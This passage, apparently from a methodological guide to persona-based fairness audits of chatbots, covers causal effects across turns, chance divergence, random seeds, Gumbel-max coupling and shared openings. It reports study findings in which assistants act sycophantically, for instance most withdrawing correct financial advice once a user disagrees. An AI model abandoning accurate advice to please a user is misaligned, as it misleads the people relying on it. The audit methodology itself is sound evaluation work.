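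An auditor can divide the 13.4 points exactly among the turns by switching the cue one turn at a time and running every conversation to its end. With B's cue in all four turns, the success rate is 52.2%. Switching to A's cue in the first turn adds 3.1 points, and then switching the second, third and fourth turns adds 3.3, 3.4 and 3.6. These figures sum to 13.4, but each turn's share depends on the order of switching, as with the cue and the policy. If the auditor starts with the last turn, that turn gets 3.1 points and the first gets 3.6.

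Real conversations are less regular than this example because the probabilities depend on the history. If the auditor measures fixed-history effects only on transcripts of the teacher's conversations, the test will rarely cover month-to-month tenancy, which the assistant led the warehouse worker to discuss. Any unequal treatment in that discussion would change the total effect but not the single-turn estimates.

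Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, draw a similar distinction in criminal justice. A police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to bring charges. Their second-stage effect changes only the race that the prosecutor perceives, among people whom the police have already arrested:

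second-stage effect = average of Y(Black) − Y(white) among those arrested

Their total effect changes the race that both officials perceive. With R for the arrest decision, it is

total effect = average of Y(Black, R(Black)) − Y(white, R(white))

Suppose the police arrest a Black man whom they would have let go if they had perceived him as white, and the prosecutor would charge anyone with the same file, whatever their race. The man's case adds to the total effect of perceived race but not to the second-stage effect, which covers only the charging decision. In a conversation, the earlier turns correspond to the arrest, and the next reply corresponds to the charging decision.

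Gaebler and colleagues doubt that this separation works for many decisions made by a single person, such as an officer's use of force, because it is hard to imagine changing the race the officer perceives once the decision is under way. A chatbot is also a single decision-maker, but an auditor can swap the cue between turns because a language model generates each reply from the whole input.

They also show that a total effect depends on the event at which the analysis begins. An analysis that begins with the arrest leaves out the decision to stop the person, and one that begins with the stop leaves out the decision to patrol that neighbourhood. Similarly, if an assistant has stored notes from earlier conversations, an audit that begins with the first message of a new conversation takes the results of earlier treatment as given.

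### Conversations as treatments

Political scientists face a similar problem when they use conversations with chatbots to change people's attitudes. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a study of whether incivility affects attitudes to democratic institutions. The researchers randomly assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it. They end up having different conversations despite the same assignment, and the personal traits that produced the difference may also affect their attitudes.

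Fresh and Shin therefore separate several effects that researchers tend to treat as one. In their studies, the researcher controls the chatbot and observes the person, whereas in a persona audit the researcher controls the simulated user and observes the chatbot.

| Effect in Fresh and Shin | What changes | Nearest counterpart in a persona audit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The condition, often a bundle of instructions and an opening message | Total effect of the persona |
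| Opening message | The chatbot's first message | A different opening message from the user |
| Policy | The rule by which the chatbot chooses its messages | A different simulator policy with the same cue |
| Message, given the history | One message after an identical history | One different user message after an identical history |
| Conversation | The whole transcript | One transcript rather than another |
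| Feature | A property of the transcript, such as incivility | How many needed questions the assistant asked |
| Dosage | Cumulative exposure to a feature | How many unhelpful replies the user received |

They also consider the effect of a message among conversations whose histories are similar on some summary measure, such as how civil the conversation has been, and the average of that effect over all the conversations in the data. The fixed-history effect is most like the effect of a message given the history, except that the auditor changes the cue and keeps every message the same.

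Random assignment is enough to estimate the effects of an assignment, an opening message or a policy, but not the effects of anything that emerges during the conversation. Fresh and Shin's third proposition is that conversational paths are endogenous, meaning that participants' own traits help to produce them. Comparing people who had different conversations therefore combines the effect of the conversation with the differences between the people.

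An auditor who sorts transcripts by what happened in them can make this mistake too. Suppose an audit has 100 conversations with forthcoming users, who score 9, and 100 with terse users, who score 5. The assistant asks about photographs in 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, and asking has no effect on the score. Conversations with the question average (80 × 9 + 40 × 5) / 120 = 7.7, and those without it average (20 × 9 + 60 × 5) / 80 = 6.0. The question appears to raise the score by 1.7 points, but the whole difference arises because the assistant asks it more often of forthcoming users, who score higher either way.

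### From human respondents to simulated ones

Fresh and Shin write about human respondents, and not all the obstacles they describe are as serious for simulated ones. To estimate the effect of a message within a conversation, they have to assume that nothing outside the recorded history influences both the next message and the outcome. This is unlikely with people, because a respondent's curiosity or distrust may shape both the conversation, in ways the transcript does not fully capture, and the attitude the researcher measures afterwards.

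In the basic simulation loop, the assumption holds by construction for the assistant's replies, because each reply depends only on the history, the cue and a random draw, and the score comes only from the transcript. The assumption can fail for the user's messages if the simulator carries a private plan from turn to turn, because the plan influences both the message under study and later ones.

Human conversations also vary so much that each history is practically unique, so researchers can't compare different messages that followed the same words. A chatbot auditor can return to any recorded history and generate the missing continuation. The auditor can therefore also observe the kind of outcome needed for a pure direct effect, which here is how the assistant would answer the warehouse worker after the history that the teacher's cue produced.

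Audits also require a stable policy. Fresh and Shin warn that a chatbot that learns from earlier respondents no longer gives later ones the same treatment. In an audit, the same problem arises if the provider updates the assistant halfway through, or if the assistant remembers one simulated user when it answers the next. Being able to rerun conversations also doesn't make the simulated user more realistic.

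### Interactional bias and separate splits

Auditors may also want to know whether certain kinds of user behaviour lead to better advice, for example whether disclosing more facts raises the score. Correlating the number of facts disclosed with the score can't establish this, because each participant's behaviour in a conversation is partly a reaction to the other's. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) call this problem interactional bias in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*. People write "you're welcome" after someone has thanked them, so the phrase will be more common in conversations that went well, but saying it more often would not improve a conversation.

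Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to measure behaviour and outcomes in separate sets of conversations. They tried it on data from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service that works by text message, using 4,861 counsellors with at least 80 conversations each. One outcome was whether a conversation reached a proper close or the texter stopped responding. Closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and abandoned ones 20.0, and counsellors with longer conversations had higher closure rates. But abandonment itself shortens a conversation, so they measured each counsellor's typical length in the even-numbered conversations and the closure rate in the odd-numbered ones. Most of the relationship disappeared. When they also compared only counsellors who worked the same shifts, because texters' problems vary with the time of day, what remained was not statistically significant. Counsellors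 who tended to write longer messages still got better ratings under this method.

Persona audits meet one condition of this remedy almost automatically, because separate runs don't influence each other unless the assistant has a memory. But they violate the condition that the other party's peculiarities average out across conversations. The service met that condition by assigning texters to counsellors at random within a shift, whereas every run of a persona gives the same assistant the same cue. If the assistant asks warehouse workers fewer questions, they will disclose fewer facts in the even-numbered runs and get worse advice in the odd-numbered ones. Splitting the runs removes chance differences between them but not the assistant's consistent reaction to the cue, which the auditor would then mistake for an effect of the user's reticence. It would be safer to measure disclosure in conversations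 where the assistant does not receive the cue.

### Which effect measures unfair treatment?

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that statistics cannot settle this kind of question. He distinguishes an all-else-equal effect, which compares people who differ only in race, from a within-race effect, which compares racial groups that each have their own typical mix of traits. Both are causal, and a suitable randomised experiment can estimate either. In his reanalysis of an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate, the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero and the within-race effect was positive.

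Leavitt's case for the within-race effect also supports the total effect of the persona. He cites a study of the French labour market that compared a Muslim and a Christian applicant, both of Senegalese origin. The study isolated religion, but it left out the people at the centre of the French debate, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. Similarly, we may learn little about the service most warehouse workers get from an audit that makes the warehouse worker write like a teacher. If an assistant serves only articulate users well, groups with less practice in writing will get worse advice even if the assistant never infers who they are.

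As with subject knowledge, this requires accurate data about the groups. The gap is 2.0 points only if every teacher is forthcoming and every warehouse worker is terse. Suppose that 80% of teachers and 40% of warehouse workers follow the forthcoming policy, and the rest follow the terse one. Teachers then average 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 7.0 = 7.8, and warehouse workers average 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 6.0 = 6.6, so the within-group gap is 1.2 points. If 60% of both groups were forthcoming, the all-else-equal gap would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7 points. Pairing one stereotypical teacher with one stereotypical warehouse worker gives 2.0 points, which overstates both gaps.

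The other objection is that the assistant can't use a date that nobody has mentioned, so some of the gap may not be its fault. Leavitt describes how health researchers deal with a similar problem. The American Institute of Medicine does not count differences in care as disparities if they are due to clinical needs or patients' preferences. Researchers who follow this definition give both groups the same distribution of health status but let income and education differ as they do in reality. An auditor could likewise keep the facts of the case and the user's goals the same and let the manner of writing vary. Reticence is hard to classify because it may be a preference the assistant should respect or an obstacle a good adviser would help the user overcome, and no experiment can decide which.

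The total effect of the cue fits the ordinary idea of direct discrimination more closely. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) defines the causal version of that idea by two necessary conditions, that a person is treated worse than others and that the person's race causes the worse treatment. An audit tests for both conditions if it changes only the cue, and it also counts the harm that an early reply does to the rest of the conversation.

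Some critics deny that race can be separated from the traits that go with it. Leavitt discusses one of them, Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that an all-else-equal comparison misunderstands what a racial category is. Leavitt replies that an unusual combination of race and other traits is atypical but still well defined. He concedes, though, that when two groups behave very differently, no single mix of behaviour can represent both. In an audit, this means that the effect of the cue has no single value. It was 0.5 with one policy and 1.0 with the other, so an auditor who tests only talkative users may miss most of the problem. The simulated user's behaviour also contributes to the effect. If the assistant asks the two personas different but equally sensible first questions, and only one question suits a terse user, the final gap is a real consequence of the cue, but it is debatable whether the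 assistant has treated anyone unfairly.

The fixed-history effect avoids that difficulty, because no simulated user writes anything after the cue changes. The assistant has the same information in both cases, so a difference in its replies is hard to excuse. Gaebler and colleagues think their second-stage effect closely matches the legal concept of disparate treatment, which concerns actions with a discriminatory motive. But they do not rank it above the total effect, and they acknowledge that the police report in the prosecutor's file may itself be discriminatory.

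The main objection to using the fixed-history effect in an audit is that it takes the earlier conversation as given. By the third turn of the tenant example, the history contains a question about the lease, an answer that sounds like a legal complication, and no mention of photographs. Given that history, the assistant might advise a teacher exactly as it advises the warehouse worker. The fixed-history effect would then be zero, even though the assistant's earlier replies rarely lead teachers to that history.

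## Chance divergence and what a fixed random seed controls

Each of the three effects is an average over many possible conversations, but an auditor has only a limited number of transcripts. A difference between the teacher's conversation and the warehouse worker's therefore means little until the auditor knows how much two conversations with the teacher differ. The auditor can measure this with a same-persona control, which means running one persona on one task several times without changing anything.

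### How far identical runs drift apart

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested how assistants respond to users who press them for agreement or reassurance. A simulator played each user from a fixed profile and plan, for five messages and five replies. As a control for chance divergence, they reran 200 scenarios, running each three times with each of three assistants. This gave 1,800 pairs of conversations that differed only by chance. Half the scenarios tested for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts don't justify, and half tested whether the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. Another language model compared the two transcripts in each pair and classified all but three pairs.

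Only 2% of pairs were essentially the same conversation in different words. The table combines them with pairs that differed only in small details.

| How the two runs differed | Sycophancy scenarios | Empathy scenarios | Average turn of the first split (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in wording, order or small details | 27% | 14% | 2.6 |
| Different facts and requests, but the same relevant behaviour by the assistant | 35% | 62% | 3.3 |
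| Different relevant behaviour, such as holding a position in one run and giving it up in the other | 38% | 24% | 4.2 |

Conversation pairs split latest when the assistant's relevant behaviour differed between them. Pulipaka and colleagues take this as a sign that small differences build up until they change the outcome in a borderline case. Alternatively, the classifying model may have dated the split in these pairs to the turn where the behaviour changed rather than to the first change in content.

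The classifying model attributed the divergence to the simulator in 69% of pairs, to the assistant in 21% and to both in 10%. The simulator writes the first message, so it has the first opportunity to depart from the other run. Pulipaka and colleagues added names, documents and figures to each plan to keep reruns on the same scenario. Many persona cards provide less guidance than this, and a simulator with a less detailed card may well diverge more.

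The overall results were much steadier than the conversations. Each assistant's failure rate varied by 3 to 5 percentage points between repeats of the sycophancy scenarios, and by 4 to 11 points for the empathy scenarios. Yet the judge, a separate model that scored the transcripts, gave the two runs different pass or fail verdicts in 29% of sycophancy pairs. These figures are consistent. If a scenario fails with probability q, two runs get different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of one verdict is half that, q(1 − q). Disagreement in 29% of pairs therefore implies an average variance of 0.145. Over 100 scenarios, the failure rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.145/100), or 3.8 points, which is within the range of 3.6 to 4.1 that Pulipaka and colleagues calculated. An audit of 100 tasks can therefore give a fairly stable average even though a single pair of transcripts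 is very weak evidence.

Some of this variation may come from the scoring. The judge changed its verdict in 25% of the sycophancy pairs where the classifying model found no difference in relevant behaviour. An auditor can measure the judge's contribution by having it score the same transcripts twice.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing whether a persona changes what a simulated user does, not just how it sounds. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each went through the same surveys, chats, websites and apps three times. Their pass rates varied little between repeats, with a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, but two repeats gave the same result on only 74.3% to 92.0% of individual tasks.

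A simulator can also stay in character while the conversation changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played people with mild, moderate or strong signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Differences between conversations with identical instructions made up 6.8% of the total variance in the personas' own questionnaire answers and 7.2% in an observer's ratings. These shares are small partly because the three levels were far apart, with average observer ratings of 0.35, 15.60 and 20.00. They also measure how strongly the persona came across, so a simulated teacher could be equally talkative in every run and still mention the photographs in only some of them.

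### Excess divergence

To find out whether two personas differ by more than chance, an auditor can subtract the differences within each persona from the difference between them. If d measures how much two conversations differ, then

excess divergence = average d between A and B − ½ (average d within A + average d within B)

Let d be 1 if the assistant's first question differs between two conversations and 0 if it doesn't. As before, the assistant first asks the teacher about the photographs 70% of the time and about the lease 30% of the time, so two runs with the teacher begin with different questions in 42% of pairs. Suppose it asks the warehouse worker each question first half the time, so two of those runs differ in 50% of pairs. A run with the teacher and a run with the warehouse worker also differ in 50% of pairs. The average within a persona is 46%, so the excess divergence is 4 percentage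 points.

Both personas need a control, because an auditor who repeated only the teacher's conversations would calculate an excess of 8 points (50 − 42), while one who repeated only the warehouse worker's would calculate zero. Deng and colleagues have a partial control in their customer-service tasks. They ran the neutral user three times per task and each persona once, which measures chance variation for the neutral user but not for the personas. Each neutral run also began with a separately generated first reply, while the persona runs all reused the one from the first neutral run. The neutral runs therefore contain a source of variation that the comparison between personas does not.

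Excess divergence can be much smaller than the difference in behaviour that produces it. In the example, the assistant asks the teacher about the photographs 20 percentage points more often, but the excess is only 4 points. When there are two possible questions, the excess equals the square of the difference in rates, here (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04. An auditor who already knows which behaviour matters should compare its rates directly. Excess divergence is more useful for whole transcripts, where the auditor may not know in advance what will differ. It can show that the persona affects the conversation, but not which persona gets better service.

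Without a control, an assistant that answers inconsistently can look like one that reacts to personas. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed short simulated conversations before questions from existing health and safety tests. The simulated users varied in first language, education, insurance status and style. Its measures included the flip rate, the share of questions on which the assistant's result changed in either direction from its result on the question alone. The assistants ran with some randomness, and Kondrup and colleagues averaged over five seeds.

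An assistant that gets a question right 80% of the time would flip in 32% of comparisons (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if the auditor asked the same question twice. Averaging over seeds makes the flip rate more precise but doesn't remove the chance flips. Kondrup and colleagues give no flip rate for repeats of the unchanged question, so it isn't clear how much of their result is due to the simulated users. Their other measure, the share of correct answers that became incorrect, has the same problem. It reached 12.5% on the safety questions and more than 17% on the health questions, but the assistant in this example would reach 20% by chance.

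### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A control measures chance variation, and fixing the random seed can sometimes reduce it. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. The model then adds that token to the text and recalculates the probabilities.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most probable tokens. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 stay the same at T = 1 and become 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 1.

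The sampler's randomness comes from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. If the input and the model's calculations are also identical, the reply will be too.

In a persona audit, the inputs differ because one contains the teacher's cue and the other contains the warehouse worker's. With the same seed, the assistant's sampler applies the same random numbers to two slightly different sets of probabilities, so the replies may match for a while but can diverge at any point. Fixing the assistant's seed does not control randomness in the simulator, or in the judge if it is a language model, because each has its own sampler.

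### Common random numbers

Researchers who run simulations often use the same random numbers for both sides of a comparison. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces this technique, known as common random numbers, to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall. Write X for the score of a conversation with the teacher and Y for the score of one with the warehouse worker. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

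The last term is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance is zero if the two conversations use separate random numbers, so if each score has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2. If the shared seed produces a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference falls to 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8.

Sharing seeds also makes the average difference more precise. *FlowCred* (2026), which uses the technique to train video generators, divides the expression above by M to get the variance of the average difference over M seeds. In this example, 40 pairs with shared seeds would be as precise as 100 pairs without them, since 0.8/40 and 2.0/100 are both 0.02.

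The technique reduces variance only if the correlation is positive. At −0.2, the variance would rise from 2.0 to 2.4. *Luck Is Not Skill*, a paper on training language model agents, includes a counterexample to the claim that sharing random numbers always reduces variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found gains in a simulated economy when outcomes with the same seed were positively correlated, and notes that with no correlation the technique is equivalent to independent runs.

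Sharing a seed doesn't change the average difference, because each conversation on its own is as random as before, so a pair of free-running conversations still measures a total effect. The shared seed removes some noise from the estimate, but it doesn't hold the history fixed or separate the effect of the cue from that of the simulator policy.

### Coupling two replies with the Gumbel-max rule

How similar two replies stay depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. One method, the Gumbel-max rule, keeps them similar when their token probabilities are similar. It chooses each token in three steps.

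1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Add a separate random number to each one, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

With p(t) for the probability of token t and U(t) for its random number, the rule is

chosen token = the t with the highest value of log p(t) + U(t)

The rule picks each token t with probability p(t), so it gives the same distribution of replies as any other correct sampler. To couple two replies, the auditor uses the same U(t) for both.

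Suppose the assistant is choosing between the words "photographs" and "lease". Their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 with the teacher's cue, and 0.55 and 0.45 with the warehouse worker's cue. Before the noise is added, the log probability of "photographs" is higher than that of "lease" by log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for the teacher and by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for the warehouse worker. With the same noise for both personas, the replies differ only if the noise adds between 0.20 and 0.41 more to "lease" than to "photographs", which happens 5% of the time (0.60 − 0.55). With independent noise, they would differ 49% of the time (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55).

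In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) developed this approach to compare different models on the same questions. They proved that shared noise reduces the variance of the difference in scores when both models choose between the same two one-token answers. They proved the same for one-token answers from a larger vocabulary, provided that the models sample with the Gumbel-max rule and their probabilities are similar enough.

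Another common rule lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and chooses the token whose segment contains a random number. Sharing the random number between personas works less well under this rule, because a change in one probability moves the segments after it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one persona and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the other. Sharing the random number gives different tokens 20% of the time under this rule and 13% under the Gumbel-max rule, compared with 65% for independent draws. Fixing the seed can therefore keep conversations more closely matched in one system than in another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the standard sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library for running language models, uses the Gumbel-max rule.

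In the main experiment, Llama models of different sizes answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. With shared noise, comparing the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples to reach the same precision. The reduction rose to 75% for very similar models and nearly disappeared for very different ones. If the two models' scores have equal variances, these reductions correspond to correlations of 0.4, 0.75 and about zero between the scores.

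These experiments compared different models on the same prompt, whereas a persona audit compares one model's replies to different prompts. The mathematics depends only on the two sets of probabilities, so the method should also help when a cue changes them slightly. But the savings above come from one-letter answers, and they don't show how much correlation remains after a long reply, let alone a conversation.

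### Measures that depend on the pairing

Shared noise leaves the average difference unchanged, but it can change results calculated from each pair, such as the share of pairs in which one persona gets the better reply. Suppose "photographs" is the better choice in the previous example. With shared noise, the teacher gets the better reply in 5% of pairs and the warehouse worker never does. With independent noise, the teacher gets it in 27% of pairs and the warehouse worker in 22%. The difference between them is 5 points in both cases, but an audit that reported only how often the warehouse worker did worse would make the gap look much larger with independent noise.

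With more than two groups, using shared rather than independent noise can even change their ranking by win rate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of replies from six versions of Llama. Under independent noise, the 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself. Under shared noise, the 8-billion-parameter model alone ranked first. An auditor who compares several personas by win rate therefore has to report how they paired the conversations, or compare average scores instead.

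### Why a seed loses its grip

Shared noise may keep two replies identical for many tokens, but they can diverge at any of the hundreds of tokens in a conversation. Suppose the cue gives each token a 0.5% chance of differing between the personas while the preceding text is the same. A 100-token reply would then be identical for both personas with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, so 39% of replies would differ. After five replies of that length, 92% of conversations would have diverged, even if the simulator added no variation of its own.

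The first difference between the two replies is often trivial, such as "could" in place of "can". From then on, the model calculates its probabilities from two different texts, so the same random number may select different words in each. If one reply ends with a question about photographs and the other with a question about the lease, the simulator has to answer a different question in each conversation. The random numbers are still shared, but they become less and less likely to affect both conversations in similar ways.

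The auditor can measure how much of the benefit of a shared seed remains by running a few pairs with shared seeds and correlating their final scores. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance of the difference between scores drops from 2.0 to 0.8, so the audit needs far fewer conversations. If it has fallen to 0.1, the variance drops only to 1.8.

### One seed per conversation or one per turn?

An auditor can set a seed once at the start of the conversation or set a new one before every reply. With a single seed, the sampler works through one sequence of random numbers. Suppose the first reply has 180 tokens for the teacher and 150 for the warehouse worker, and each token uses one set of random numbers. The second reply then starts at the 181st set for the teacher and the 151st for the warehouse worker, so the sampler uses different random numbers for the two replies even if the assistant faces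 the same choice in both.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of large populations, such as a comparison of an epidemic with and without vaccination. Both runs use the same sequence of random numbers, but one extra event early in one run shifts every later draw, so the same encounter between two people gets different numbers in the two runs. The paper proposes tying each draw to the identity of the event, such as "person i meets person j at time t", rather than to its place in the sequence.

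In a conversation, the simplest equivalent is to calculate a separate seed for each message from a base number, the speaker and the turn number. The assistant's third reply then starts with the same random numbers for both personas, however long the earlier messages were. This is better than one seed per conversation, but it aligns only the start of each message. If the two histories differ, the same random numbers are still applied to different choices.

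Each turn needs its own seed. Sending the same number, such as 42, with every request can distort the result. In the earlier example with four needed questions, a gap of 5 points per turn grew to 13.4 points over the conversation because the turns were independent. In the extreme case where a repeated seed makes the assistant either ask all four questions or miss all four, the gap stays at 5 points. Running the audit again with other base seeds would not correct this, because the turns within each conversation would still depend on each other.

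### Variation at temperature zero

An auditor can set the temperature to zero instead of managing seeds, so that the sampler always takes the most probable token, but a hosted service may still give different replies to the same request. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A service usually processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then change too. The provider may also update the model between two requests. Both effects limit how exactly an auditor can replay a recorded conversation.

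Seeds have the same weakness, because they fix the random numbers but not the probabilities. Hosted services also differ in whether they accept a seed, so an auditor has to check for the particular model and date. Even if a service accepts one, the provider still controls the sampler. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that their method could work for commercial models but requires access to the next-token probabilities. They ran their experiments only on models with public weights.

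An auditor can test whether a seed makes a chatbot's replies repeatable by sending one request 20 times with the same seed and counting the distinct replies. If there are several, the seed at best reduces noise. The simulator and judge are easier to control, because the auditor can run public models for both on their own hardware. Pulipaka and colleagues did this because a model with fixed weights can't change through an unannounced update.

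Temperature zero also changes what the audit measures. Most users get replies with some randomness, so the auditor usually wants to know how often each persona gets the better reply. Suppose the assistant would normally ask about the photographs with probability 0.60 for the teacher and 0.55 for the warehouse worker. At temperature zero, it asks both about the photographs every time, and the 5-point gap disappears. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, it would always ask the teacher and never the warehouse worker, and the 10-point gap would grow to 100. Neplenbroek and colleagues turned randomness off in their test of conversation topics, which makes their comparisons easier to repeat but doesn't show how large the differences would be at an ordinary temperature.

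### One seed is one draw

Auditors sometimes fix a seed so that others can reproduce their results, but a reproducible result can still be due to chance. If seed 42 happens to produce a question about photographs for the teacher and one about the lease for the warehouse worker, it may produce the same two questions every time. The result then looks stable, although it is a single draw from all the conversations that could have happened.

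Suppose an assistant makes a particular choice with probability 0.60 for one persona and 0.55 for the other. If both runs use the same Gumbel noise, the choice will be the same for 95% of seeds and different for the other 5%. An auditor who uses one seed will therefore almost always miss the 5-point gap, and will otherwise greatly exaggerate it. Auditors who try several seeds and publish the most striking pair of transcripts can make an assistant look biased even when it treats both personas identically on average.

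The solution is to draw many seeds before looking at any results, use each one for both personas, and average the differences. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* treats the seed as the unit of randomisation, so each seed contributes one observation, the difference between its two outcomes. The number of seeds an audit needs depends on the size of the effect and on how correlated the paired outcomes remain as the conversations proceed. Same-persona controls also need different seeds. If the auditor reran the teacher with the same seed on a fully repeatable system, the two transcripts would be identical, the measured chance variation would be zero, and any difference between the personas would look like a real effect.

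## Shared openings and scripted user messages

Fixing a seed only makes two conversations more likely to stay alike. An auditor can also fix part of the conversation in advance so that it is identical for every persona. This part may be just the opening (the first user message and the assistant's first reply) or a script of all the user's messages.

### One saved reply for every persona

Deng and colleagues used shared openings in PersonaChatBench for health, coding, finance, customer service and travel. For each task and assistant, they sent the opening question, saved the reply, and had every persona continue from there. If the assistant had used a tool before replying, for example to look up a customer's account, they saved the result too. In mathematics, each simulated student wrote an opening in character and the tutor answered it separately, so differences between students there include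 the effect of the opening. Scores in mathematics still differed least between personas, by 1.57 points compared with 7.02 in health, but 15 of the 20 assistants scored above 90 in mathematics, which left little room for a difference.

The health tasks show how much can change after a shared opening. Across 3,887 pairs of conversations, the gap between the informed, forthcoming patient and the private, hurried one was 7.08 points (95% confidence interval 6.37 to 7.80). Both conversations in each pair began with the same complaint and the same first reply, so the gap must have arisen later. The likely cause is a 15.93-point gap in the facts that the assistants obtained. Each of the 200 cases had a fixed list of medical facts, 27 on average, that the simulated patient could disclose, and the assistants obtained about four more per case from the forthcoming patient.

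In finance, many conversations diverged immediately, because the neutral user usually left after the shared reply and persona users rarely did.

### Measuring what an assistant takes back

A saved reply shared between users also gives the auditor a baseline for measuring what later messages change. In finance, the grading model credited some points of advice if they appeared in any reply, and others only if the assistant still held to them at the end. Deng and colleagues compared conversations in which the neutral user left after the shared reply with conversations in which a persona user continued from it. Any point credited to the neutral user's conversation was therefore in text that both users had received.

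Some points count if they appear in any reply, so later messages can't remove them. The persona users' conversations still lost 4.4% to 6.0% of these points, so this loss measures the grading model's inconsistency. For points that depended on the assistant's final position, conversations with four of the six standard personas lost 5.1% to 7.1%, which is hardly more. With the other two, the loss was 16.3% when the user asked to see the reasoning and 13.4% when the user disagreed on instinct. On one question about hedging, 16 of the 17 assistants that had first given the experts' preferred answer withdrew it when the user disagreed. Without a shared reply, the auditor could not have distinguished advice an assistant withdrew from advice it never gave that user.

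### Why only the first difference disappears

Suppose both tenants write "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" and receive the same saved reply, which ends by asking about photographs. The teacher says there are some and adds the move-out date, while the warehouse worker answers "yes". The assistant now has two different histories to respond to, and all the causes of divergence remain. The personas follow different policies, later messages may reveal who they are, and each new reply involves a random draw. In the reruns by Pulipaka and colleagues, even identical personas diverged within the first few messages on average. A shared opening of two messages would have delayed many of those splits but not prevented them.

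Deng and colleagues give two reasons why their comparisons do not isolate the effect of a single trait. Each persona combines several traits, and each can change what information the assistant receives. The two patients in the health comparison differ in medical knowledge, concern for privacy, patience and initiative. Any of these differences could account for the gap, even when the conversations share an opening.

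An auditor can avoid bundling traits by changing one at a time. Within two pairs of health personas that differed only in their initial trust in the doctor, average scores differed by just 0.17 and 0.21 points. Initial trust may matter little, or the simulator may hardly have expressed it. For the distrustful, private patient, a reviewing model detected the assigned traits in only 18% of the opportunities to show them.

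In customer service, each of the eight personas changed one trait. Compared with the neutral customer, assistants completed 7.2 percentage points fewer cases when the customer gave up early and 7.5 points fewer when the customer wanted to know the reason for a decision. Even a single trait affects the outcome through the rest of the conversation. In one case, 17 assistants correctly restored a customer's service, then passed the customer to a manager although the company's policy was to close the case. The 7.5-point gap is therefore the whole effect of a customer asking for reasons, including the assistant's mistakes in handling that request.

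### Problems with a shared opening

A shared opening has to suit every persona. In the finance tasks, the opening was the original question, which was often in expert language, but one persona was new to finance. A reviewing model judged 376 (21.9%) of the conversations with this persona invalid, and in 336 of those it objected only to the opening message. An assistant that has just read an expert's question may also make its next reply too advanced for a novice.

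A shared reply makes sense only if the opening contains no identity cue. In the original tenant example, both users introduced themselves first, and the conversations diverged when the assistant asked the warehouse worker about the lease. If the auditor had saved the teacher's reply and used it for both users, the audit would have missed that question. Auditors need a separate test, such as the single-message paired test, to detect unequal treatment in the first reply.

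A saved reply is also only one sample of what the assistant might have said. Suppose the assistant's first question is about the photographs 70% of the time and about the lease 30% of the time. The teacher scores one point higher than the warehouse worker after the question about the photographs and four points higher after the question about the lease. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 points, but an auditor with one saved reply would find a gap of either one or four points. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks. To draw a conclusion about a single task, the auditor has to save several replies and continue the conversation from each.

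The size of a gap also depends on which tasks the auditor chooses. Deng and colleagues kept finance questions only if scores had differed widely between personas in trial runs, and also used trial results to select the coding and customer-service tasks. On a typical finance question in the final set, the best and worst conditions differed by 22 to 24 points, while repeated runs of the same condition differed by about 5. Personas clearly can matter on such questions, but because of the selection, these gaps are larger than on an ordinary finance question. Deng and colleagues describe no such selection for the health cases.

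### Scripts from Reddit posts

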